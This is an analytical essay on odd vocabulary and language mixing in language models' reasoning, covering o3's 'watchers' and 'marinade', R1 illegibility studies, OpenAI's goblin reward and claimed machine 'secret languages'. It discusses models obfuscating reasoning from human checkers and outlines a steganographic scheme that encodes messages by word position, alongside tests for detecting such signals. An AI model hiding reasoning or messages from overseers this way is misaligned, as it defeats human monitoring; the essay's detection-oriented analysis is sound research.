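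Training does not, on average, make a useless word more common if the word appears equally often in right and wrong attempts. The word has to appear more often in right attempts, either by luck or because it tends to follow good reasoning. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, describes how this could happen. A model reasons well, stumbles and repeats a word, then gets the right answer. Training reinforces the repetition along with the reasoning.

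Meta's researchers reported something similar in CWM, a model for programming. According to a passage that the researcher Bronson Schoen quotes in a comment on 1a3orn's post, gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase again later, when some attempts containing it succeeded.

The wording isn't entirely free to wander. Many training set-ups subtract a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point:

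score = reward − β × D

D measures how far the next-token probabilities have moved, with the same formula that Chen and colleagues used to compare languages, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages sudden changes in vocabulary. But small shifts can add up if developers train in several rounds and measure D from the latest model each time.

### Foreign words in the reasoning

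Apollo Research found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, against 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex system card. The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning often made sense as substitutes for English ones in otherwise English text. They were also more frequent where the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

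The loops make the 0.55% figure harder to interpret. A foreign word in a passage that repeats twenty times counts twenty times, so a few bad transcripts could account for much of the total, and the card doesn't report them separately. Apollo also counted tokens rather than words, and a single Arabic or Korean word can be several tokens. Apollo was testing for deception and sabotage, so the rate in everyday programming may differ. Even so, the card doesn't explain the 34-fold rise over GPT-5, which is large enough to need an explanation.

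*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* investigates when in training language mixing begins. The researchers gave successive versions of two model families the 500 problems of MATH500, a mathematics test, in Chinese and in English. The table shows how often the reasoning switched between the two languages.

| Model | Latest main stage of training | Chinese problems with a switch | Switches per Chinese problem | English problems with a switch |
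|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Basic training | 14.8% | 1.98 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Rewards for right answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | Rewards for right answers | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rewards for right answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.0% |
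| DeepSeek-R1 | Rewards for right answers and for consistent language | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.0% |

In the Qwen family, training on human examples and preferences reduced language mixing, and rewarding right answers brought it back at a much higher level. The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well. R1-Zero had no reward for consistent language, so it should have mixed languages the most, as DeepSeek had reported, but it mixed them much less than R1. The researchers suggest this may be because they always took the most probable token. They also call their conclusion about reinforcement learning preliminary, because the models differ in other stages of training too.

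They have better evidence from a single small model, whose language mixing they tracked through training. The mixing increased steadily, and attempts that mixed languages succeeded more often than single-language attempts at the same problem. Under GRPO, that correlation is enough for the mixing to spread, even if it contributed nothing to the success.

Because the model always took its most probable token, none of the language switches in the table can come from random sampling. At each switch, the model ranked a token from the other language first. Reinforcement learning could thus produce the kind of confusion point that a lower temperature can't fix.

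The last column matters most for readers of English. QwQ-Preview, which mixed languages the most, used Chinese in its reasoning on only three of the 500 English problems (0.6%). Nearly all the switching was from Chinese into English, so it doesn't show a general tendency to insert foreign words into English.

Some switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is a single token, while each of the two Chinese alternatives takes two and is more ambiguous in mathematics. The popular idea that a foreign word can be more efficient is therefore correct for this word, although training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward saving a token. Other switches seem more like a sign that the model is struggling. Sometimes the model changed language altogether after getting stuck, and it often still failed. Switching also became slightly more frequent as the reasoning grew longer.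 This fits Apollo's finding about loops, since in both cases odd wording accompanies reasoning that has gone badly.

DeepSeek tried to prevent the mixing in R1 with a second reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek's paper, as quoted in the comments on 1a3orn's post, reports that the reward caused a "slight degradation" in performance. The reward also barely penalises single stray words. A 1,000-word chain with one Chinese word still scores 0.999. A chain full of "marinade" and "illusions" scores 1, since both words are English. DeepSeek used a similar reward for a later model, V3.2, but 1a3orn still found the Chinese for "at least" in its English reasoning.

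### The vocabulary of o3

In a joint study, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared the words in o3's reasoning with ordinary text. 1a3orn cites the study's finding that "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in o3's reasoning on science questions as in human writing. For "overshadow", the ratio reportedly reached about 60,000.

These ratios are so high partly because the words are rare elsewhere. If "marinade" normally occurs once in two million words (an assumed figure), 8,344 times that rate is about once in 240 words, which is still several times on a long page of chemistry.

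The model o3 uses odd words in at least two ways. It uses "watchers" to mean people who might be reading its reasoning or testing it, and a reader can work that out from the context, as with any jargon. By contrast, it sometimes repeats "illusions", "overshadow" and "disclaim" ten or more times in a row, in sentences that don't parse.

The loops may come from safety training rather than from rewarding right answers. Schoen, who worked on the joint study, later reported on samples of o3's reasoning from before its safety training. New terms such as "Redwood" (the name of an AI safety organisation, which the model seems to use for whoever is testing it) were already common, but the long repetitions were much rarer. He concludes that the loops result mostly from the safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on examples of reasoning. This surprised him, because OpenAI's papers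 and statements had given him the impression that its safety training had little effect on how readable the reasoning was.

Asking a model what such words mean can't settle the question. The writer nostalgebraist asked o3 to work out the meaning of "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim". It counted letters, tried ciphers and synonyms, then repeated the whole phrase 14 times in a loop, without connecting the loop to the question. Schoen objects that a model may handle words in a user's message differently from the same words in its reasoning. That is possible, so o3's failure doesn't prove that the words are meaningless.

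### Six possible causes

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text, which can operate together. Removing the odd words should have different effects depending on the cause.

| Cause | How the odd words arise | Expected effect of removing them | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, better language | They help the model to reason more compactly | Performance drops a great deal | Word frequencies follow the pattern of human languages |
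| Spandrels (by-products) | They happened to accompany good reasoning | Little or no effect | They have little influence on later tokens |
| Context refresh | Filler pushes a failed line of reasoning further back in the text | Some loss, at least over repeated attempts | They come in large blocks, and less often in models that can use tools |
| Deliberate obfuscation | They hide the reasoning from human readers | No prediction given | More common where humans are likely to check |
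| Natural drift | The wording changes at random, as languages do | Penalising them in training costs nothing | No gain in efficiency |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | No prediction given | More common on unusual questions, without a large rise during training |

The entry for drift concerns training a model to avoid the word, rather than deleting the word from a finished model's reasoning. A drifted word may have replaced an ordinary one, as "watchers" has replaced "evaluators". Deleting it could then hurt performance as much as deleting any other noun, while training the model to use "evaluators" instead should not hurt performance. So a drop in performance after deletion would show that the new word has some function in the reasoning, but not that it works better than the old one.

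The evidence counts most clearly against obfuscation. If o3 used "marinade" to hide its reasoning, the word should be more common in alignment tests, where humans are more likely to check for bad behaviour. It was slightly less common there, at 6,943 times the normal rate compared with 8,344 on the science questions. 1a3orn also sees no way for a model to learn to hide its reasoning unless developers rewarded or punished the reasoning for its content. The comparison of rates covers only some words, though, and "watchers" would presumably give a different result.

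### What happens without the odd words

The best removal experiment removed a whole language rather than single words. *The Impact of Language Mixing* masked all English text tokens, so QwQ-32B-Preview had to reason about Chinese problems entirely in Chinese. Its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points (28 of 500 problems), a drop that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0017).

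On fill-in questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, the same restriction *improved* accuracy. The researchers think the model does better on this kind of question in Chinese but switches to English because English usually works well. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's description of mixing as a strategy. Since mixing helps on one test and hurts on another, it may simply be a habit.

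The paper acknowledges another possible explanation for the 5.6 points. Masking repeatedly forces the model away from the word it ranked first and onto text it would seldom have written, which could harm its reasoning even if English had no advantage. Masking also removes useful technical terms along with any stray words, so the result can't show that each switch helped.

To separate helpful switches from harmful ones, the researchers compared complete answers with and without a switch at a given position. They used the results to train a small network, called a probe, that took the model's internal numbers as input and allowed, blocked or forced switches. Accuracy rose by 1.62 points on MATH500 and by 2.92 on the Chinese examination questions, averaged over five random splits of the problems.

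The second gain is hard to attribute to the probe, because its score for telling good switches from bad ones on those questions was indistinguishable from zero, averaging 0.00014 with a standard deviation of 0.0040 across the splits. A probe trained on MATH500 scored slightly below zero on the same questions and still raised accuracy by 2.12 points. The MATH500 result is more credible, since the probe's score there was clearly positive, but the gain is small.

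DeepSeek's language reward is also a removal experiment, but it acts during training. 1a3orn takes the resulting drop in performance as a sign that random drift can't be the whole explanation. This inference is weak, since any second reward can pull training away from right answers. The result is also no evidence about words like "marinade", which the reward doesn't penalise.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose gave DeepSeek-R1 100 difficult science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o grade how hard the reasoning was to read. Much of it looked like gibberish. Jose ran R1 through an outside company, Targon. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code but ran R1 through another company, Novita.

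| | Targon (Jose) | Novita (repeat) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Score of 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With Novita's version of R1, the gibberish vanished and the answers improved. On the questions where Targon's version was least readable, it was wrong 78% of the time, while Novita's was wrong 48% of the time. This counts against question difficulty as the whole explanation for the gibberish and the errors. Most of the gibberish probably came from a faulty installation, like ChatGPT's in February 2024, rather than from R1's training. No official DeepSeek copy of R1 was available for a final check.

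Jose called the repeat "pretty convincing" and accepted that his paper did not support some of its claims. He also reported criticism that GPT-4o had marked down readable but hard-to-follow text. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes the limits of using models as judges and the difficulty of reproducing illegible reasoning in open models.

Jose defends a narrower claim, based on generating 100 answers to each of 100 questions. Answers with readable reasoning were hardly more likely to be correct overall, although readability could help or hurt on individual questions. He also notes that unreadable text may help a model even when readable text would have helped it more. The reply in *r1 cot illegibility revisited* accepts this. The repeat experiment compared gibberish with readable reasoning but did not test what happens if R1 stops as soon as its text becomes unreadable.

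In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose raised another problem with deleting the odd words. A model that normally writes them has learned to continue from text that contains them, so it may do worse without them simply because the text is unfamiliar. Replacing them with ordinary words would be a cleaner test.

Results may also differ between models without contradicting each other. A remark in *exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* suggests that one model may produce gibberish without using it, a second may use it where ordinary words would also work, and a third may depend on it. All three cases could start with gibberish that appeared by accident, if a model gradually learns to use whatever text is there.

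### Is drift the default?

Researchers disagree about whether this normally happens when developers reward only the answer. Schoen argues that it does, and that such training will at least shift the meanings of words unless developers prevent it. He compares the result to personal notes whose shorthand has evolved until nobody else can read them. He doesn't claim that models invent a whole new language, and he agrees that the long loops are probably useless.

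1a3orn and nostalgebraist think o3 is unusual. In nostalgebraist's experience, the reasoning of Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and several other families is much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3. If heavy training on answers naturally produced odd wording, it should be common among these models. On this view, the wording depends largely on a model's reasoning style before reinforcement learning. 1a3orn suspects that later OpenAI models resemble o3 because the company trained them on o3's reasoning.

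Schoen replies that readable reasoning proves little, because outsiders rarely know what a developer did to make it readable. Anthropic's models are the main example. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it stopped directly rewarding readable reasoning before Claude 4.5, and the reasoning stayed readable. But the newer models had learned from the reasoning of older ones, and some reasoning text had accidentally reached the system that assigned rewards. Either could have kept the reasoning readable.

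If readable models aren't evidence against Schoen's view because of what their developers may have done, they aren't evidence for it either, and nostalgebraist asks what observation would refute it. Schoen similarly objects to explaining every unreadable model by a flaw in its particular training. The safety training of o3 doesn't fit easily with either side's view, because it acted directly on the reasoning and seems to have made it *less* readable.

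Some apparent drift has a simpler source. DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning drops verbs and shortens names as it goes on, apparently in imitation of the way people abbreviate, which saves letters but not tokens. Its developers penalised length, so the clipped text can look like a compressed private language. However, 1a3orn found that "Dog" takes one token and "Dg" takes two, and that writing the words out in full cut one passage from 92 tokens to 89.

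The occasional Chinese in such reasoning can also look human. In one case, a phrase meaning "also don't know" ended in the wrong character, but one pronounced the same as the right one (*dào*). People who type Chinese by sound easily make this mistake. A model doesn't type, so it presumably learned the error from text that people wrote in a hurry.

Schoen also cites the 0.55% figure for GPT-5.3-Codex as a sign that unreadable reasoning persists. The figure is better evidence of language mixing than of drift in meaning. The coherent substitutions that Apollo describes kept their ordinary meanings, and anyone who knows the language can read them. The same is true of the Arabic word for "low" in a recipe.

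The evidence so far suggests that rewarding only the answer lets the vocabulary drift, and in o3 it drifted a long way. Researchers don't yet know whether it usually drifts that far. To find out, they would need to train the same model several times with the same rewards, from different starting points, and keep the reasoning out of every later stage of training. Comparisons between finished commercial products lack these controls.

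### Goblins

OpenAI's "goblin" problem arose from a reward that favoured a word directly. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had a reward for playful style, so the reward depended on the wording itself. In the cases above, the reward depended on the answer, and the odd words were a side effect.

OpenAI found the connection by checking which settings produced the word "goblin". The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that of the other settings. The company then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher average scores to the outputs containing either word.

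The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as the words became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. A model has one set of weights, so a habit that training strengthens in one setting can appear in another. OpenAI also describes a loop that would reinforce it:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of these mention goblins.
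2. The model mentions goblins more often.
3. Developers reuse some of its answers as examples in later training.
4. The model learns the habit again from those examples, now without the original reward.

A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many uses of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" also appeared suspiciously often, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

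The model used "goblin", a known English word, with its usual meaning in a metaphor. The reward would have favoured the word however the vocabulary split it, so tokenisation plays no part in this explanation. The word also did not need to help the model solve anything. OpenAI found the cause only because it could compare usage across settings and inspect its own rewards.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. The company also dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. For its programming tool Codex, OpenAI instructed the model to avoid creature words.

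## Cases in which odd output was taken for a code

OpenAI traced the goblins by searching its own training records. People outside a company can usually see only the output, and some have concluded that a machine had a secret language or that somebody was using the machine to pass messages. Three well-documented cases involve an image generator, a translation service and a pair of bargaining chatbots.

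### DALL-E 2's word for birds

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, turns a written description, or prompt, into pictures. It spelled badly, and when a prompt called for lettering, the pictures often contained gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, reported that the gibberish had meanings. Their method required only the ability to enter prompts:

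1. They asked for a picture with words in it, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles".
2. They copied out the gibberish in the picture. In this case they read "Vicootes" and "Apoploe vesrreaitais".
3. They entered each string as a new prompt. "Vicootes" produced dishes of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds.
4. They used these results to interpret the first picture, and suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfere with their vegetables.

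Another string, "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", seemed to mean bugs. When the researchers joined the two strings with the English word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. They also prompted the model with a caption from a picture of two whales talking about food, and it produced pictures of seafood.

The paper's claims are weaker than its title suggests. The bug string produced bugs in only about half the pictures, and mostly other animals in the rest. Daras and Dimakis acknowledged that finding reliable strings took a lot of experimentation. They also suggested an explanation that doesn't involve a language. DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, a model that converts text into a list of numbers, and the list for "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may be close to the list for "bird".

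Other people's tests gave mixed results. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, added "3D render" to the bug string and got undersea creatures and rocks, as Vice reported. Adding "cartoons" gave him grandmothers, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. Hilton's best guess was random chance, though he conceded that something odd was going on. The bird string gave much more consistent results. Vice described it as always producing birds, and Daras and Dimakis got birds from it in several artistic styles, with an occasional flying insect.

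The AI researcher Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the string produced birds, but called its connection to the lettering in the pictures spurious. He explained that DALL-E 2 pieced letters together without consistent spelling and produced different "secret words" every time.

The most serious objection is that CLIP gives every string a list of numbers and DALL-E 2 draws something for every list, so it isn't surprising that some nonsense produces birds. If the strings were a vocabulary, DALL-E 2 would also write the same string again when a picture needed a word about birds, which Daras and Dimakis did not show. Even their transcriptions were uncertain. They give the whales' caption as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea" in the paper, where they say this is only close to the lettering, and as "Wa ch zod rea" on their web page summarising the work.

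### Pieces of Latin

This string may have produced birds so reliably because of its tokens. Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, pointed out that Apodidae and Ploceidae are the Latin names of two bird families, the swifts and the weavers. Under CLIP's byte-pair encoding, the string shares opening tokens with both names. *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary* reports a similar suggestion from a Twitter user about the pieces "apo" and "plo". If captions of bird pictures in the training data often included these names, the pieces could have become associated with birds. Haslett found a related effect in language models with Chinese characters that begin with the same token.

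Millière offered this only as a possible explanation, and perhaps a partial one. Testing it would mean entering each bird name on its own, along with strings that begin like "Apoploe" but end differently, and comparing how often each prompt produces birds. Even a clear result would not explain how the string got into the farmers' picture.

Millière then made up words whose origins were known. He joined parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds (*uccelli*, *oiseaux*, *Vögel* and *pájaros*) into "uccoisegeljaros", and DALL-E 2 drew birds. Words he made without regard to token boundaries, such as "oisvogajaro", worked just as well. Some of his words also worked in DALL-E mini, a separate model with a different tokeniser. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on one exact way of splitting a word into tokens, although words cut elsewhere may still contain familiar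 pieces.

Some made-up words worked because they looked like Latin species names. They produced images of living things, and English roots narrowed the result. For example, "cutiosus adorablensis" gave cute mammals, and "flyosus wingensis" gave flying insects. If Latin-looking nonsense tends to produce organisms anyway, the bug string, which gave bugs half the time and mostly other animals otherwise, needs little further explanation.

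Millière shows sample pictures but doesn't give success rates, so we can't tell from his results how often such words fail. Some clearly failed. For example, "Farpapmaripterling", made from four words for butterfly, produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini. An article in The Conversation reports that removing single letters from the gibberish strings changed the pictures in very specific ways, and that the proposed explanations don't fully account for this.

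Tokenisation of the input may well have played a part in this case. Familiar pieces in a strange word can affect what DALL-E 2 draws, but that doesn't show that shared pieces make a chatbot write a strange word in an English reply.

### "Lorem ipsum" and NATO

The case of Google Translate in 2014 also began with Latin, or something close to it: the designers' filler "lorem ipsum", which comes from a scrambled passage of Cicero. A researcher known as Kraeh3n was proofreading a document that contained the filler when she noticed that Google Translate, which took the words for Latin, rendered them as "China". She and Michael Shoukry, of the security company FireEye, then tried other combinations. Krebs on Security (2014), a news site about computer crime, published the results, including these:

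| Input | English translation |
|---|---|
| lorem ipsum | China |
| Lorem Ipsum | NATO |
| lorem ipsum ipsum ipsum Lorem | China is very very sexy |
| consectetur Sit Sit Dolor | Russia May Be Suffering |
| sit sit dolor dolor | He is a smart consumer |

The researchers wondered whether they had found a covert channel, perhaps one for evading Chinese censorship. Shoukry asked contacts in the US intelligence industry whether publishing would endanger any secrets. Just before midnight on 16 August, Google Translate began returning "lorem" unchanged. A Google spokesman said the company had fixed a bug that aligned the Latin filler with unrelated English text.

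Google Translate then worked by statistics. Its software compared documents with existing translations and looked for phrases that often corresponded. In its simplest form, the estimate is

p(e | f) = count(f, e) / count(f)

where count(f, e) is the number of times the foreign phrase f lined up with the English phrase e, and count(f) is the number of times f lined up with anything. Readers of Krebs on Security suggested how the filler could have got in. If a website has a finished English page and a foreign-language page that still contains "lorem ipsum", software can mistake the two for translations of each other.

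Suppose this happened 10,000 times, with thousands of different English phrases. If "China" lined up 100 times and every other phrase fewer, "China" would be chosen, even with a probability of only 1%. A commenter who said they worked in machine translation gave much the same explanation, and suggested that "China" appeared often because of training on news text.

The reverse translations are good evidence for Google's account. After the fix, Shoukry noticed that "China" still translated from English into Latin as "Lorem ipsum dolor", and a reader got "Lorem ipsum" from "placeholder". A reader of Language Log's *Lorem China* entered "Welcome" and got "Lorem ipsum dolor sit". That match would be unlikely in a spy's code but expected from unfinished websites, since "Welcome" is a natural heading for a web page.

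Kraeh3n was not convinced. She thought somebody had exploited the corrections that Google Translate accepted from users. Such tampering was possible, but the translations were changing slightly from day to day. That would make them a poor code, because the receiver might decode the wrong message.

Tokenisation almost certainly had no part in this. Sennrich and colleagues introduced byte-pair encoding to machine translation only in 2015, and the false matches between pages are enough to explain the output. The effect of capital letters, which looked like a key to a code, would also arise if the software counted "lorem ipsum" and "Lorem Ipsum" as separate phrases.

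### Facebook's negotiating bots

In 2017, two chatbots produced odd text while talking to each other in an experiment at Facebook. *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment, in which the bots had to divide a shared pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own point values for the items and could not see the other's. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on the final deal.

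When the researchers updated both bots during this practice, their language drifted away from English. One bot wrote lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated several more times. The other answered with "you i everything else" and a row of full stops. The bots drifted because there was "no reward to sticking to English language", as Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained. The same freedom may have produced o3's odd vocabulary.

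The researchers then kept one bot fixed as an imitator of people and trained only the other. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they gave that bot one update on human dialogues. This largely kept the language from drifting. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. On human test dialogues, it was 5.47 for the purely imitative bot and 5.86 for the one trained to win. Lewis and colleagues caution that some of this difference may reflect a change of strategy rather than worse English.

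The paper and Facebook's blog post, both published in June, mentioned the drift and the remedy. By the end of July, news outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017), the Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News called the episode an "artificial intelligence emergency". Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible", as quoted in Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017).

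Mike Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it stopped the experiments in which the bots didn't use English normally and changed the training. The bots produced nonsense because the reward didn't favour normal English, though The Register attributes it to "a software bug".

Tokenisation doesn't explain the drift, in which the bots rearranged and repeated common English words. The training dialogues came from workers based in the United States, and the researchers replaced any token that occurred fewer than 20 times with a marker for an unknown word, so the bots had no foreign vocabulary to draw on.

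The suspicion of a code is better supported here than in the other two cases. Lewis said that the bots had, in some sense, a simple language that was hard for people to understand. Batra gave the example of repeating "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Such conversations sometimes still ended in a successful deal, according to a report in The Atlantic that the linguist Mark Liberman quotes in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*.

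Neither point shows that the published lines carried information. The bot repeated "to me" seven or eight times, but the pools in the paper held at most seven items of three kinds, so the repetitions can't have stood for the number of balls. The lines also hardly changed from one turn to the next, so they could hardly have expressed a changing offer. The successful deals are weak evidence too, because two bots could agree if both had learned the same default split. Batra's example shows how such a code might work, but it doesn't decode the published lines.

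### Why a code seems plausible

When an unexpected word makes sense, people tend to think somebody chose it, because accidents usually produce nonsense. This rule works badly for language models, which can produce a word with the right meaning in the wrong language, as with the Arabic word for "low" in the recipe. Google Translate's output seemed deliberate for a different reason. The system had learned from English written by people, so even its false matches were recognisable names and phrases, and "China" and "NATO" happen to sound like the subject of a secret message.

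Readers also see an unrepresentative sample. The Conversation warned that people had "cherry-picked" the public DALL-E 2 images from many outputs, and few researchers then had access to the model to check. The users who posted Arabic words in April 2026 had no reason to post the replies that contained none. In an essay on claims that machines have invented languages, Shoemaker observes that later versions of the claim focused on examples that people can read. Many outlets printed the Facebook bots' exchange word for word, although the experiment's main results were about negotiation.

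Selection can begin with the researchers themselves. If a fraction *q* of nonsense strings consistently produces pictures of something recognisable, the chance of finding at least one such string in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 5%, someone who tries 60 strings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that succeeds. Daras and Dimakis describe selecting parts of the gibberish and trying different strings, but they don't report how many they tried. Testing the successful string again, as they did with "Apoploe vesrreaitais", shows that it is stable, but not how many other strings failed.

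The interpretation was also flexible. Birds seemed to confirm the method because farmers might well talk about birds, but farmers might equally talk about rain, dogs or tractors. Writing down a prediction before step 3 would have made the test much harder to pass.

People who are puzzled by a word often ask the model about it. When ChatGPT answered that its Arabic words had slipped in by mistake, it was continuing from the conversation, which contained the words but not the probabilities behind them. If the sampling software happened to pick an unlikely word, there may be no reason for the model to report. Asking whether a word is a secret signal also makes the model more likely to discuss secret signals, so its saying that the word was a code would be no better evidence than its denying it.

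DALL-E 2 had no way to indicate that a string meant nothing, so it always produced an image, which people could take for a translation. When o3 tried to interpret its own odd vocabulary, the attempt also resembled codebreaking, but it did not establish that the vocabulary was a code.

### What an odd word could carry

The suspicion is still not foolish, because trained agents can express a lot with one signal. In an experiment at OpenAI, agents with a large vocabulary came to use a single utterance to mean a whole sentence, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". The researchers wanted a language that people could interpret, so they added a reward for using words that were already popular.

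A sender could also hide a message in an otherwise normal reply. Suppose the sender and receiver agree on a numbered list of 500 messages, and the sender replaces one word of a 500-word reply with its Arabic equivalent. Replacing the 212th word sends message 212. The word's position carries log₂ 500, or about 9 bits of information, even though the reply still makes sense and a translator would find no error in it.

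An artefact could produce the same reply. The Arabic word's position would then depend on where it happened to be a strong candidate for the next word, and the receiver could learn nothing about the list from it. A single screenshot isn't enough to distinguish an artefact from a code, however suggestive the word is. Distinguishing them requires testing many replies, some written with the supposed secret available and some without it.

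## How to tell an artefact from a message

Words carry a message only if their choice depends on some information beyond what shapes every reply, and a receiver can recover that information from the words. Every word in a reply depends on the question, the training text and perhaps a random draw, including the Arabic word for "low" in a yogurt recipe. To be a message, that word would also have to vary with something the conversation doesn't show, such as a yes or no that a sender wants to pass on.

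Researchers who train software agents to communicate test separately whether a signal carries information and whether the receiver acts on it, because the first can be true without the second. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on a game whose payoffs changed at random every round. Before moving, each agent could send the other a symbol without penalty. The symbols came to carry information about the sender's next move, but changing the symbol had practically no effect on the other agent's choice in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) makes the general point that an informative signal doesn't guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore it.

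Lowe and colleagues then trained new pairs and replaced every symbol with a random one before it arrived, so the symbols could not help either player. The link between symbols and moves was still about as strong as before (0.198 against 0.202 in the smallest games, where 0 means no link). It arose because the same layers of the network fed both the choice of move and the choice of symbol. When separate networks made the two choices, the link fell to 0.028.

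That experiment suggests a meaning for "intended" that doesn't depend on whether a machine can intend anything. A link between words and hidden information is intended if it exists because a receiver can use it, either because a person designed it that way or because training rewarded the receiver's success. The agents' symbols fail this test. An odd word can therefore turn out to be one of three things:

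| Outcome | Does the word depend on hidden information? | Does the link exist for a receiver? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | No | No | An unlucky draw that puts "et" in place of "and" |
| Information without intent | Yes | No | "Goblin", which hinted at ChatGPT's Nerdy setting |
| Intended message | Yes | Yes | A watermark |

By OpenAI's figures, about two in three mentions of goblins appeared in replies to users who had chosen the Nerdy personality, while those replies made up only one in forty of the total. A reader could therefore have used the word to guess the setting, although nobody had designed it as a signal.

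### Eight tests, and who can run them

| Test | What it needs | Open to an ordinary user? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the exact tokens and settings | Token numbers, model version, sampling settings | Partly: the text, the date and the conversation |
| 2. Look for a cause in the prompt | The whole input, including hidden instructions | Partly |
| 3. Inspect the probabilities of the rival words | An open model, or a programming interface that returns probabilities | No |
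| 4. Resample many times | Repeated runs of the same prompt | Yes, slowly |
| 5. Replace the odd word with its English equivalent | A way to edit the reply and let the model continue from it | Rarely |
| 6. Test whether the word tracks a hidden variable | A guess at the secret, and control over it | Only if the user can set the variable |
| 7. Test whether a receiver does better with the word | Fresh replies, and a person or program to guess the secret | Only where test 6 is possible |
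| 8. Examine internal activity | The model's weights | No |

Anyone with some programming skill can run all eight on an open model, but the results apply to that model, not to ChatGPT.

### The reply and its prompt

A screenshot is a poor record of a reply because it can't distinguish Latin and Cyrillic letters that look identical, or the two tokens for "to" in GPT-4's vocabulary. Copying the text preserves the characters but can leave the tokens uncertain, because a vocabulary often allows several ways to spell the same string. Only the software that ran the model has the token numbers. A record should also include the model's version, the date, the sampling settings and the whole conversation. The record proves nothing by itself, but the later tests depend on it. A fault may not last, and ChatGPT's gibberish of February 2024 was over within hours.

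The second test starts with reading everything in the model's input. Earlier messages, uploaded files, custom instructions and stored memories can explain a foreign word, as an earlier exchange in Japanese did for one of Ace Linguist's cases. Removing them one at a time and rerunning the prompt shows which matter. Companies also add instructions that users don't see and can seldom remove. OpenAI did publish a command that starts its programming tool Codex without the lines about goblins, so anyone can compare the two versions.

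A prompt can also contain a cause that a reader would not recognise. In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues told the model Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, then asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%, although nothing in the prompt was about cats.

### Rival words and repeated runs

The third test is to check how probable each candidate word was at the position where the odd word appeared. If "and" had a probability of 97% and "et" 0.2%, the software happened to pick an unlikely word. If "et" ranked first, the model itself favoured it. Neither result is evidence of a message. Suspicion is more reasonable when unlikely words appear more often than their probabilities imply. If a stray word has a 0.2% chance at each of 1,000 positions, about two should appear. Twenty would mean that something besides the recorded probabilities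 was influencing the choice, perhaps a software fault, an editor or a signal. A count near two does not rule out a signal, because a signal can consist entirely of likely words.

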